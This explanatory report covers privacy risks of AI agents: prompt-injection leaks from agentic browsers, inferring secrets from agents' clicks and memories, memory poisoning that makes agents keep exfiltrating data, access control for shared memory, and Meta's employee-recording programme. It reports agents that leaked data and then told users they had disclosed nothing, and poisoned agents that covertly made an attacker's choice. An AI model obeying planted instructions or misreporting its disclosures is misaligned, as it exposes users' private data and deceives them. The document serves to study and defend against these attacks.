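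How often the agents leaked data depended heavily on the type of page. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms but 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages. BrowserOS, using GPT-5.4, leaked in 81% to 100% of runs on the forms and 3% to 42% on Reddit, depending on the private site. An attacker controls a whole form but only a post or comment on Reddit. Forms also exist to collect information, so an agent may be less likely to treat a request for personal details there as suspicious.

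Hostile text can also make an agent fetch data it hasn't yet seen. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the security firm Trail of Bits describes attacks on several unnamed products. The agents reused the user's cookies whenever they opened a page, so planted text could make an agent open a site where the user had signed in, read something private and send it elsewhere.

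Trail of Bits compares this to cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which a malicious page misuses a visitor's logged-in session on another site. Browsers and websites spent years building defences against it. In another demonstration, the firm sent a user a private Instagram message containing instructions. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent followed those instructions and leaked contact names or parts of other messages.

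The problem extends beyond the now-closed Atlas. Callahan reports on the news site Forkast that in August 2026 the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. The user only had to visit a compromised page. The report gives no success rates, so it doesn't show which of the five resisted best.

### Profiles inferred from an agent's choices

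An agent can also reveal information about its user through the options it clicks on a website. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a trade union's membership list and later registers the user for a community event. The event's site lets people sign up through their union or without naming an organisation. If the agent picks the union, the site's access log records the user's affiliation.

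Shahriar and colleagues built 100 tasks of this kind, covering 20 types of secret, and ran 9,760 sessions with six models. The agent first learned a secret on one site, then visited another. The second site offered a revealing option for each possible secret and a general option that worked equally well. Every session included an instruction not to tell any website about the user's other accounts or personal details.

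Agents with a secret chose the matching option in 61.1% of sessions. Agents with a different secret chose that same option only 1.2% of the time, so a general preference for certain options can't explain the result. Agents without a secret chose the general option 87.2% of the time, compared with 31.2% for agents with one. The models seem to have applied the instruction only to stating facts, and not to clicks that can reveal the same information.

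In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing. Claude, for example, opened a help guide for Premium customers and then said it had only used the plan's name "internally to pick the correct guide to open".

Agents often revealed the user's occupation and subscription level but rarely revealed which bank or health provider the user had, and they often chose to enter health details by hand rather than import them. They leaked more when the first task had required them to use the secret. The test sites were simple imitations. Each secret came from earlier in the same session, so the study doesn't show how long a fact keeps influencing an agent's choices.

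*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied information that agents had kept in long-term memory. The attacker is someone the agent deals with on the user's behalf, such as a collaborator or a service provider. This person can't see the memory or ask about it, but can make ordinary requests and observe the answers.

Their method, UMPeek, looks for choices the agent made that the request didn't specify. Suppose a client asks Marta's agent to suggest restaurants, and the agent suggests only vegetarian ones. That might reflect Marta's diet, or it might be chance. UMPeek repeats the request, then tries a different one, such as arranging catering for a meeting. It keeps the guess about her diet only if later choices fit and none contradicts it.

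Li and colleagues tested this on 48,969 cases, using four sets of tasks and three memory systems, with up to 16 follow-up requests per case. They scored each attack with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of true facts found. UMPeek scored 0.619, and the best of seven existing attacks scored 0.100. In a balanced subset of the cases, about 63% of UMPeek's guesses were correct, which is a separate measure from F1.

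Most of the information came from choosing the follow-up questions well. In that subset, UMPeek scored 0.651, while a fixed list of about as many questions scored 0.281. The first answer alone revealed almost nothing.

The researchers also tested commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, allowing only three requests per case. UMPeek's average score was 0.500, against 0.180 for the best alternative. For each service, the researchers tested only 20 facts, all of which they had confirmed were stored, so the results don't measure how much of a whole profile an outsider could recover.

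Checking each answer for private information didn't stop the inference. After 16 follow-ups, recovery with two such checks was still about 65% and 90% of what it was with no defence. Holding back choices that personalisation had influenced worked better but made the agent less useful.

The study is about personalised agents in general, and its attack works only if the attacker can send them requests. Outsiders can't do that when an agent takes requests only from its owner, but the websites it visits can still observe its choices.

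### What long-term memory adds

In most of the browser tests, the agent had read the private data minutes before leaking it. With long-term memory, an agent could leak data it learned months earlier. In Jarin and colleagues' test, the emails Gemini wrote already drew on unrelated earlier chats. If Marta's agent read hostile text on a supplier's website, the attacker might be able to obtain an overtime figure from the spring, even if she hadn't opened payroll since.

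Memory can also let an agent get around limits on what it may open. In the Washington tests, Comet couldn't read a tab from another site. But when Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked it near the end of the tests which animals the fictional Alice liked, it listed seven, citing past conversations and pages they had visited. ChatGPT also carried information between chats, though it sometimes confused which tab the information had come from.

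In the University of Washington's account of the study, Roesner says the agents mixed information from different sites "likely because they were revising and compressing their memory". The paper did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because a summary of several pages can easily lose the record of which source each fact came from. Without that record, software can't apply rules based on where data came from.

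An agent that loses track of where information came from is also more vulnerable to memory poisoning, in which an attacker puts false information into its memory. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a user who visits a fake bank site listing a false phone number. The agent might recognise the site as a fraud at the time, but later retrieve the number without remembering its source. They did not demonstrate this example, but it would work without hidden instructions, as long as the agent had read the page.

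Planted instructions can persist too. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) exposed agents to a malicious instruction in one session, removed the content containing it, and then gave them a normal task in a new session. In one case, an imported note contained an instruction to name the wrong company as the recipient of a reimbursement. The agent named that company in a later expense summary, even though the note was gone and the records had the correct name.

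Agents that had stored an instruction from outside content followed it in 59% to 76% of later tasks, depending on the agent and model. In 56% of cases on average, the agent made the attacker's choice, completed the task and showed no unusual behaviour, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything. These figures exclude cases where the agent didn't store the instruction. The first task also explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which probably made it more willing to save one. The results therefore don't measure the risk from reading an ordinary web page.

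A poisoned memory can also cause an agent to keep leaking data. *ZoneClaw* (2026) tested attacks on a computer-controlling agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.6. One scenario, BCC Exfiltration, named after the blind-copy field in emails, succeeded in 12 of 15 trials when the user started the later task and in 9 of 15 when the task ran on a schedule. In every successful attack, the agent still did what the user wanted.

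How an agent handles memory affects the risk. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, and found HERMES considerably easier to poison with subtle cues. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory automatically at the start of each session. Those features spare the user repetition, but they also give a planted instruction more chances to take effect.

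### How developers have responded

Ukani and colleagues reported 13 problems to the agents' developers in October and November 2025. They list only one as patched, Comet's missing phishing warnings, which Perplexity fixed by 2 December. Browserbase dismissed all four reports about Director, including one about an outdated version of Chromium, but had updated the browser by mid-November. Browser Use removed a setting that left saved passwords unencrypted on Linux before the researchers could report it. Amazon kept the same setting in Nova Act and added a warning to its documentation.

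Google gave the report about Project Mariner's phishing warnings its second-highest priority, Amazon paid a bounty for a similar report while it continued to investigate, and OpenAI dismissed the one about ChatGPT Agent. When told about the form-filling leaks, Anthropic asked for more information about its two products and Browserbase took no action, so the researchers list no fix for these leaks, which most directly exposed what users had told their agents.

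Roesner and Kohlbrenner had useful exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. When the university later described the work, Perplexity had also declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox had not responded. The companies Trail of Bits contacted declined to coordinate on disclosure, so Trail of Bits named no products in its account.

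Some products have safeguards. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet continues on its own once started. The index found no published safety evaluation specific to Comet, though Perplexity has published research on prompt injection. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites, such as banks. Google tries to limit Gemini in Chrome to sites related to the current task, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not determine how it decides which sites are related. Limits on which sites an agent can open may not restrict what it does with facts already in its memory.

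Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. An agent with material from one site in its context could send requests only to that site, and an agent with material from two or more sites could send none. This would block most of the thefts described here. But if Marta's agent had to open the project board after reading the email thread, or the reverse, the rule would also have stopped it from using both for her note to the client.

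Wang and colleagues' alternative, SOPGuard, labels data with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes it to another site. It eliminated the leaks in their tests and added 2% to 6% to running time, but it relies on the user reading each request properly. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that people often don't, especially when software asks them repeatedly, and they recommend avoiding AI browsers for now.

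## How can one colleague's data reach another?

When a company's staff share an agent's memory, the agent can pass one person's information to another without any attack or hostile website. The memory holds facts from many people, so the agent has to determine which facts each person may see.

Office apps usually use an access list to decide who may see a document or fact. The list for a payroll file might name three people, while everyone can open the staff handbook. But a shared memory also contains items that no app made a list for, such as a summary of four documents or a link between a person and a project.

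According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, systems with several agents either share all their memory, which leaks private information, or keep each agent's memory separate, which stops the agents from learning from each other. The survey calls access lists for written memories a "natural but unexplored" solution, but researchers at Accenture had already attached permissions to individual memories in *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025). Several other teams have since built similar systems.

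### Connectors and captured pages

When a connector reads a file through the app's own interface, it can also read the list of who has access and store it with its copy of the file. When a colleague later asks a question, the software can check that list before using the file. Atlassian says that data from customers' own connectors enters its Teamwork Graph "with its access controls intact".

Alternatively, a connector can leave the data in the app and query it when someone asks a question. Atlassian offers indexing for companies that want a full search and live retrieval for those that don't want a stored copy. If a live request uses the account of the person asking, the app can apply its own current permissions. For Google Drive and GitHub, an administrator can also switch on Atlassian's connector for all staff, so they don't have to sign in individually. But the connector then probably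 needs broader access than any one employee has, so the graph must apply each file's access list correctly.

Capturing a displayed page shows what one user could see, but usually not who else may see it. If software captured the payroll page in Marta's browser, it would record the designers' names and overtime and show that Marta had access, but not which of her colleagues did. Some apps display a few names or a label such as "shared with the design team", but the software would still need to look up who is in that team. Without a list of who has access, the safe choice is to keep the memory available only to Marta.

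Software could try to work out which document a page is showing and then look up that document's permissions. *AC4A* (2026) does part of this by setting permissions on resources, such as calendar entries, and applying them whether an agent uses an app's programming interface or its web pages. Its developers tried it on apps including Outlook Calendar and Expedia, but had to write the rules connecting each interface to its resources by hand. A company would need such rules for every app it wanted to capture.

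### Permissions that were already too broad

Copying an access list accurately doesn't protect data if the list was wrong. Suppose a manager once saved a redundancy plan in a folder that all staff can open, and nobody noticed because nobody had a reason to look there. An agent that searches everything an employee can open might find the plan and quote it in answer to a question about next year's budget. Microsoft tells customers that people who add files and emails to Copilot Chat "will only see content they have access to", but that wouldn't prevent this disclosure, because the employee already has access to the plan.

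Companies can also label a document confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from using it, even for people who can open it. In early 2026 this protection failed, and Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in an advisory quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

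Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft issued an alert on 3 February and began deploying a patch within three hours of logging the fault, according to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. On 19 February the fix had still not reached some customers.

Microsoft later told The Stack that the user had written the emails, and that nobody gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". If so, the bug didn't expose one person's email to a colleague, but it did show that labels can fail while access lists keep working. Microsoft also said its data protection policies "remained intact", but Copilot wasn't following them, so this can only mean that the policies still existed.

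### Permissions that are out of date

A copied access list shows who had access when the connector last checked. If Marta's colleague Tom leaves a project on Monday and the connector next updates on Friday, his agent can keep answering from the project's files for four days. Summaries made from those files may keep the old permissions for longer.

Rezazadeh and colleagues' system avoids this by storing where each memory came from instead of a list of who may read it. Each time someone asks a question, the software checks who currently has access to those origins. The researchers tested this with five users and five agents that could each search one field of science. They repeated the same 100 questions as they added and then removed the users' permissions. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed to use at the time.

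*Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) takes the opposite approach and fixes a memory's audience when the conversation takes place. Tom would stay in the audience for anything said while he was there. That makes sense for a conversation, because Tom already knows what he heard, but less sense for a database, where someone who has lost access shouldn't keep getting answers.

### Summaries that lose their source's restriction

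*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) describes a company whose finance agent combines customers' incomes with their purchases to produce a list of the 12,400 most valuable customers, identified by customer number. The list contains no incomes, so a memory system that checks only the content finds nothing sensitive and saves it for reuse. The marketing agent isn't allowed to read incomes, but when it asks for "high-value customers" it gets the list, which gives it a clue to those customers' incomes.

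The same thing can happen with text. The software might combine details from a project board and an email to the personnel department into a note that a delivery is at risk because a designer is unwell. If it saves the note as project information, everyone on the project can learn about the illness.

Preventing this requires provenance, a record of which sources a stored fact came from. *MAP-Graph* (2026) keeps this record for memory shared by several agents and links each item an agent derived or summarised to the items it came from. Liu's system can check individual facts, but its knowledge graph also generates summaries of people and things, and these summaries may mix conversations that had different audiences. The summaries don't record where each part came from, so the software shows them only to the agent's owner.

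### Shared accounts, agents and servers

Access lists work only if the software can tell people apart, which memory systems often do by account. In Agno's developer guide *Share Memory between Agents*, agents that use the same memory table can read everything stored under the same user ID. If Marta and two colleagues share one "operations" login, the software treats them as one person, and what Marta tells the agent in confidence is available to the other two.

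Sharing an agent causes a similar problem. Letta's *Shared memory* describes company-owned storage that several agents can read. Anyone who can question one of those agents may learn what is in the storage, even if they can't open it. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that allows this by design. People who can view a saved workspace but not edit it can still ask the AI about the data behind it. A manager who shares a chart with colleagues might not expect them to be able to ask the AI about the data used to make it.

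Even Rezazadeh and colleagues' permission checks can let one colleague's data reach another. Their software checks that the user may use the agents that created a memory, and that the agent now answering may use the resources the memory drew on. It doesn't separately check whether the user could open those resources. The protection therefore depends on the company giving each agent narrow access and choosing carefully who may use that agent.

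Data can cross between companies when they share a supplier's server. On 1 May 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, released a server that let AI tools read its customers' projects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI tools to apps. On 4 June Asana discovered a bug that could have shown information from one customer's account to users of the server at other companies. UpGuard (2025), which quotes Asana's notice to customers, reports that the bug seems to have been there since the release.

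Asana took the server offline and told customers on 16 June. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the company's status page, shows the service working again the next day. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), the bug put data including tasks, comments and uploaded files at risk, and Asana estimated that it affected about 1,000 customers. There was no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or seen another company's data.

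Asana asked customers to check what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that belonged to someone else. That could be difficult if an AI tool had already saved a summary of the data in its memory, possibly without the name of the company the data came from.

### Permitted facts that reveal a forbidden one

MemJoin showed that an agent can reveal a secret by combining facts that are harmless separately. In a company, simple arithmetic can reveal a colleague's salary in the same way. Suppose a manager may see a team's average salary but not individual salaries. The average for five people is 52,000, and after Priya leaves, the average for the other four is 50,000. The team's total pay has fallen from 260,000 to 200,000, so if nobody else's pay changed, Priya earned 60,000.

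Both averages were permitted answers. Sangaraju and Vissa acknowledge that their system can't stop this, because it checks one answer at a time. Two departments with different permissions could also pool their answers outside the system.

### The intersection rule

A conservative rule for derived data is to show a fact only to people who may see every source it came from. If a fact came from three sources with access lists A, B and C, only people on all three lists (A ∩ B ∩ C) could see it.

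An assistant at a company of 200 people might write, "The launch on the 14th may slip, because Dev has already worked 30 hours of overtime and is away from the 10th."

| Source | People who can open it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll file | 3 | Dev's overtime |
| Project plan | 40 | The launch date |
| Staff calendar | 200 | Dev's absence |

If all three people with payroll access can also open the project plan, all three may see the sentence. If only one of them can, only that person may see it, and if none can, nobody may. The audience can never be larger than the shortest access list. If the software used the calendar's list instead, it would reveal Dev's overtime to 197 people who can't open the payroll file.

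The software can still tell other people part of the answer. It can tell the 40 people on the project that the launch is on the 14th and that Dev is away from the 10th, and tell everyone else just about the absence. But this works only if the memory stores the three facts separately or the software can go back to the sources.

Liu extends the idea to answers that several people will read. The agent may use a memory only if everyone in the current conversation belongs to that memory's audience. An agent that learned something in a group chat with Bob and Alice can use it later in a private chat with Bob, but it can't bring something from Bob's private chat into the group. If the software can't determine who is present, it uses only public information.

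Liu tested this on 79 invented scenarios, including attempts to pry and to plant false memories, and no forbidden fact reached the model. As Liu points out, this result follows from the rule, so the test mainly shows that the software applied the rule correctly.

### What the rule costs

A rule that shows an answer only to colleagues who can open every source behind it becomes more restrictive as the answer draws on more sources. If a colleague can open each source with an independent probability of 0.8, the chance that they can open all five sources behind a summary is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. For ten sources, it is about 0.11. An assistant that combines information from across the company would have to withhold many of its most useful answers.

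Permissions usually aren't independent, because people on the same team tend to have access to the same files. If the same 80% of staff can open all five sources, 80% can see the summary. At the other extreme, if each source excludes a different 20%, nobody can see it.

Sangaraju and Vissa tested their software in a simulated company with finance, marketing and support departments. It records every database column used to calculate a result, then reuses the result only for departments allowed to see all the sensitive columns involved. They compared it with a shared memory that checks only content, running each test 30 times on two databases.

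The ordinary memory had leakage rates of 18.8% and 25.5%, and the new rule reduced both to zero. The share of requests that the software could answer from memory fell from 95.8% to 82.6% on one database and 81.5% on the other. An agent had to calculate a new answer for about 13 more requests in every 100, using data its department was allowed to use. The permission check took less than 14 millionths of a second.

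This loss is much smaller than the 0.33 example suggests, but only two of the five business measures in each test used sensitive data, and the rule applied only to sensitive columns. A memory built from emails and documents would probably lose more, because each source may have its own access list.

### When the rule is too strict

Applied literally, the rule can restrict a fact just because a restricted source repeats it. For example, the launch date might be in both a restricted project plan and the staff calendar, which everyone can read. The software should require access only to the sources needed to support a fact, and if two separate sets of sources each support it, access to either set should be enough.

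A source's restriction can also apply to a memory that uses nothing from that source. Rezazadeh and colleagues' system records every resource an agent accessed while creating a memory. If the agent opened the payroll file and found nothing useful, the memory would still carry that file's restriction.

Companies also want to publish some facts from private sources. For example, the number of employees who finished a safety course may come from 200 personnel files that only two people can open, but the total is harmless. Someone with authority over the files could approve an exception. Software could instead classify facts as harmless automatically, but any private fact it misclassified would leak. To avoid such leaks, Liu accepts that some harmless facts will be blocked, even ones that several people learned separately.

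### When the rule still fails

The rule protects only against leaks from sources the software has recorded. When Sangaraju and Vissa recorded half of the columns behind each result, leakage was 16.3% on the first database, almost as high as with no rule, and 10.3% on the second. Leakage reached zero only when the records were at least 75% complete on one database and 90% on the other.

The researchers had software read each database query and extract the column names, so they didn't have to rely on agents to report their own sources. There were no leaks in nine exchanges between departments using this method, but nine is far too few to estimate its reliability. The method can also miss columns. Databases often contain saved queries, called views, and a view named "customer summary" might use income data that its name doesn't mention.

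Sangaraju and Vissa argue that such gaps would cause unnecessary blocking rather than leaks, because their software treats a result as fully sensitive when it can't extract the sources. But that works only if the software detects that something is missing, and it may not when a query uses a harmless-looking view.

They consider hidden inferences the most important gap. For example, if someone calculated a risk score from incomes and saved it as an ordinary column, the software would detect only the score, not the incomes behind it. The rule also inherits any source permissions that were wrong or out of date.

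Even with perfect records, permission to open a source doesn't make every use of it appropriate. Contextual integrity is the view that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. Under this view, it matters why someone has access. A payroll manager may need to know about Dev's overtime to pay him. If an agent mentions the overtime to the same manager while drafting Dev's performance review, it has followed the access list but may have broken those norms.

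### Experiments with several users

Sharing memory can save agents work. In another experiment by Rezazadeh and colleagues, five users asked questions about 609 news articles, with six agents each covering one subject. When half the questions overlapped, sharing memory reduced searches and other resource use by up to 61%, while average accuracy stayed above 90%. Sharing also reduced repeated work in a third experiment, which used 200 invented business questions and four job roles with different permissions.

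Rezazadeh and colleagues' evidence for privacy is that users reached only the agents and resources they were permitted to use. The researchers did not plant a secret and try to extract it in any of their three experiments, and they warn that the language models in their system could still cause occasional breaches.

*GateMem* (2026) tested leakage directly, in invented hospitals, offices, schools and households. Its office section has 17 long histories, with about 18 people in each. The AI learned the access rules and who was asking, then had to answer permitted questions and refuse or partly withhold answers to others. These are the office results for two of the six models tested:

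| How the agent remembered | GPT-5.4: permitted questions answered correctly | GPT-5.4: access violations | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: permitted questions answered correctly | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: access violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 89.6% | 33.9% | 90.3% | 19.3% |
| Ordinary search | 74.0% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 18.7% |
| Search with permission data | 76.0% | 19.9% | 79.9% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 79.2% | 31.0% | 74.0% | 21.1% |
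| Mem0 | 40.3% | 16.4% | 40.3% | 17.5% |

A violation means the agent either revealed protected information or answered when it should have refused or withheld part of the answer. The violation rates may therefore overstate how often agents revealed protected information. Mem0 had fairly few violations, but it also failed to answer most of the permitted questions.

Adding permission data to the search reduced violations in the office tests without making the agent less useful. In the hospital tests, it reduced GPT-5.4's violations from 25.0% to 10.9%, but correct answers to permitted questions also fell, from 64.8% to 37.1%. How much usefulness the agent loses seems to depend heavily on the setting.

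Some agents leaked information while appearing to withhold it. In one hospital case, a family member asked whether a patient's chart was for dermatology or a sexually transmitted infection. An agent using A-Mem labelled its reply redacted but still disclosed that the chart was for the infection. In these tests, the language model made the final decision about what to disclose. Sangaraju and Vissa's system instead uses ordinary software to remove forbidden results before they reach the model, so a badly worded refusal can't reveal them.

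Checking only an agent's final answer can miss leaks. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models in 1,000 scenarios. Private data appeared in 27.2% of final answers when several agents worked together, compared with 43.2% for a single agent. But the multi-agent total rose to 68.9% when the count also included messages between agents and data in their shared memory. Colleagues who can read those messages or that memory could find information that never appeared in an answer.

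The most encouraging result comes from *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026). Its system, MixUA, separates reusable lessons from protected material before it writes anything to memory. One model writes the lessons that other people may see. A different model handles the protected material and can save it only for the user it came from, so a model that has read private facts never writes a shared memory.

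The researchers tested MixUA with five invented users and seven agents doing tasks such as coding and editing spreadsheets. They hid private information, such as a half-completed loan application, among the working files. They used real people's answers to a privacy survey to decide which other facts were private for each user, so the same kind of fact could be private for one user but not another.

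After three rounds, the best version of MixUA completed 89.8% of tasks, compared with 72.0% without memory and 85.5% with one memory shared by all users. At most 0.02% of checks found a planted private fact where another user could read it. But agents using MixUA opened the planted files in only 11% to 26% of attempts, so many checks were probably for facts the agent had never seen.

Information that was less sensitive spread more easily. One user's preferences, such as a date format, appeared in another user's memory in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks, depending on the version of MixUA. The figure was 26.3% when all the users of an agent shared a single memory and the researchers also gave it the protected material. Work information such as Dev's overtime may be harder to classify than a loan application, because it is both personal and useful to the project.

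### Permission-aware products

Atlassian describes the Teamwork Graph as a "permission-aware map" of a company's work, and says that outside AI tools connected to it stay within the limits administrators have set. Administrators can also restrict what coding agents do through its command-line tool and see a log of the agents' requests. The graph holds more than 150 billion objects and links, according to Atlassian.

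Agents can also add to the graph by saving relationships they discover between people, projects and documents. Nearly a third of the more than 5 million daily requests through Atlassian's MCP server write something. Atlassian doesn't explain who can see a saved relationship when the two things it connects have different access lists. Under the intersection rule, only people allowed to see both should see the relationship, since a link between an employee and a redundancy plan could reveal as much as the plan itself.

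In Atlassian's published tests, answers that drew on the Teamwork Graph were 44% more accurate and needed 48% fewer tokens. Atlassian's results don't include a leakage rate, and the research benchmarks described here tested experimental systems and developers' tools, not the Teamwork Graph. The company's claims about permissions plausibly describe the design, but there is no public evidence of how well it works when permissions change or agents combine sources.

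Even a memory system already in use can lack basic controls. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that collects only from designated files, scans for passwords and personal data, and asks users to approve what it shares. Its developers say full production use would also require encryption, separation between organisations, narrowly limited access and auditable access controls.

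Other developers want software to decide what to share. *AIM* (2026) uses a language model to label each memory as private or shared, then enforces the label in the search index, so a memory labelled private never appears in a colleague's search. But if the model mislabels a secret as shared, a colleague's search can expose it even when the index works correctly.

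## What happened when Meta recorded its employees' computer use?

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it would record how they used their work computers. The software, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), gathered examples of office work to train AI agents. Unlike personal memory products such as Computer History, it didn't give employees a record they could search or reuse.

The two are still comparable, because both capture clicks, typing and the text on the screen. Most of the leaks described so far came from experiments with invented people, whereas MCI recorded real staff at work for about two months. The case involves three harms: an employer can collect too much data, let the wrong people see it, or use it for a purpose staff did not choose.

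### The announcement and the safeguards

According to an internal memo described in Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the software would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional screenshots. The research scientist who posted the memo on 21 April said that Meta's models struggled with simple tasks such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and that staff could help "simply by doing their daily work".

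The day before, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had told staff that the company was working towards a larger goal, a point where "our agents primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. The agents would also detect when a person had felt the need to step in, so they could do better next time. They can't learn that from cursor movements alone, because a correction makes sense only alongside the text or figures being corrected. The larger goal therefore gave Meta a reason to record what was on the screen as well as how people moved around it.

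Meta spokesperson Andy Stone promised that the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess employees' performance. He also mentioned safeguards for "sensitive content", but did not say which types of data they would exclude. Landymore reports in *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* that Bosworth assured staff the data would be "tightly controlled".

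US staff could not refuse. Bosworth told an employee who asked that there was "no opt out on your work provided laptop", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Gmail was among the approved services, and Bosworth suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email on a work computer. Marta could put her medical portal on Computer History's exclusion list, but a Meta employee's only sure way to protect a personal account on a site that MCI covered was to use another device.

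Meta did not install the software on employees' computers in Europe, which Platformer attributes to the privacy and labour laws there.

### How much the software collected

A later Reuters investigation, reprinted by Allwork.Space as *Meta's AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), found that MCI collected data from more than 200 apps and websites. Gadget Review's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program After Internal Data Leak* names Google, LinkedIn, Slack, GitHub and Atlassian's tools among them. Employees complained that the software sent so much data that some used up their monthly home internet allowance within days.

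In a question-and-answer document for staff, Meta acknowledged that MCI would also capture emails and direct messages that colleagues abroad sent to US employees. A private message from an employee in Dublin could therefore end up in the training data even if that employee didn't have the software. Spokesperson Dave Arnold responded that Meta had notified employees outside the US, and that the tool was meant to study how staff use their computers rather than what they had open. Meta also told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that EU employees' data and the recording of screen content were not part of the tool's "primary purpose". These statements describe what Meta wanted from the data and don't contradict its document about what the software captured.

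Staff were told in the same document that Meta had "dissociated" the data from information identifying employees, and so could not look up or delete one person's records. Dissociating the data makes it harder for a colleague to search for someone by name, but offers less protection against a colleague who reads a conversation and recognises the people in it. It also means nobody can have a particular message removed.

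One employee examined MCI's log files with the help of Anthropic's Claude and posted the findings internally. According to the post, Meta had attached MCI to its existing data security software, which gave MCI access to code changes, web addresses, the times when computers slept and woke, and anything people copied and pasted. The employee also reported that Meta stored this data unencrypted. Other employees replicated the analysis. Arnold called its conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to address the specific claims. The post later disappeared, and Arnold would not say whether Meta had removed it.

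If the analysis was right about copied text, that would be especially serious because passwords copied from a password manager can pass through the clipboard. Masking password fields, as Computer History does, wouldn't necessarily keep those passwords out of the record.

Meta's own documents show that MCI collected the contents of messages, including messages from people whose computers it wasn't meant to record. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), employees also feared that it would pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. A log of keystrokes and screen snapshots could contain all of these, but there is no public confirmation that MCI's did.

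### The petition and the 30-minute pause

On 12 May, employees at several US offices found flyers in meeting rooms and restrooms and at vending machines, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). The flyers called the software an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and urged employees to sign a petition.

In the *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, employees called on Meta to commit to not collecting computer-use data from staff, contingent workers or interns for AI training. They argued that the initiative would inevitably record social security numbers and health information, which a breach could expose. As evidence of the risk, they cited the €91 million fine that the Irish regulator imposed on Meta in 2024 for storing users' passwords in plain text, and a March 2026 incident in which an employee exposed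 sensitive user data by following an AI agent's faulty instructions.

The petitioners complained that executives had received a selective opt-out, and that nobody had shown employees a completed privacy review when they asked for one. Bosworth had told staff that the project "completed a privacy review". Both accounts could be true if Meta carried out a review but didn't show it to the employees who asked.

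By 19 May more than 1,000 employees had signed, according to The Star's *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026). The next day Meta laid off about 10% of its workforce. The number of signatures later passed 1,800.

Meta made its first concession on 2 June. Paul (2026), in *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*, reports that employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's Superintelligence Labs, announced the changes but remained "confident in the privacy protections" Meta had put in place at launch.

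Recording resumed automatically after the 30-minute pause, according to HNGN's *Meta Scales Back Plan To Track Employee's Computer Activity* (2026). Three groups could ask for a full exemption. The only privacy-related exemption was for people who regularly handled sensitive material. The other two were for remote workers with limited bandwidth and staff who often worked where they couldn't keep a laptop plugged in.

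A pause could help with something planned, such as checking a bank account. It was less useful when a private message arrived unexpectedly, and the sender couldn't pause the recording on a colleague's computer. Opponents continued to demand that Meta scrap MCI "entirely, immediately, forever". Quartz (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended MCI at a staff meeting, arguing that AI models improve through exposure to skilled people at work.

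### The exposure and the suspension

On 18 June Meta discovered that employees could open MCI data they weren't supposed to see. *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026) reports that an engineer said anyone inside the company had been able to access databases of MCI material. Kasriel described a narrower problem, telling employees that some data derived from MCI had become accessible to more people than intended, according to *Meta Stops Employee Tracking Program Over Security Concerns* (Ramirez, 2026).

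According to an internal document, the affected records included "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people & performance data". Kasriel said that Meta had addressed the problem within four hours, but the first fix wasn't enough and the company had to restrict access further. Meta announced the suspension on 22 June, four days after the discovery, according to *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026). The software was still collecting data from some users that afternoon. Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 0 is the most serious.

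Too many people had access to the databases, and because MCI pooled material from so many apps, one mistake could reveal private conversations and performance data together. The exposure did not require a hostile website or an agent that combined facts. Computer History keeps its finished files on each user's Mac, so it has no equivalent archive for colleagues to open. A company that gathered its employees' recordings in one place would face the same risk as Meta.

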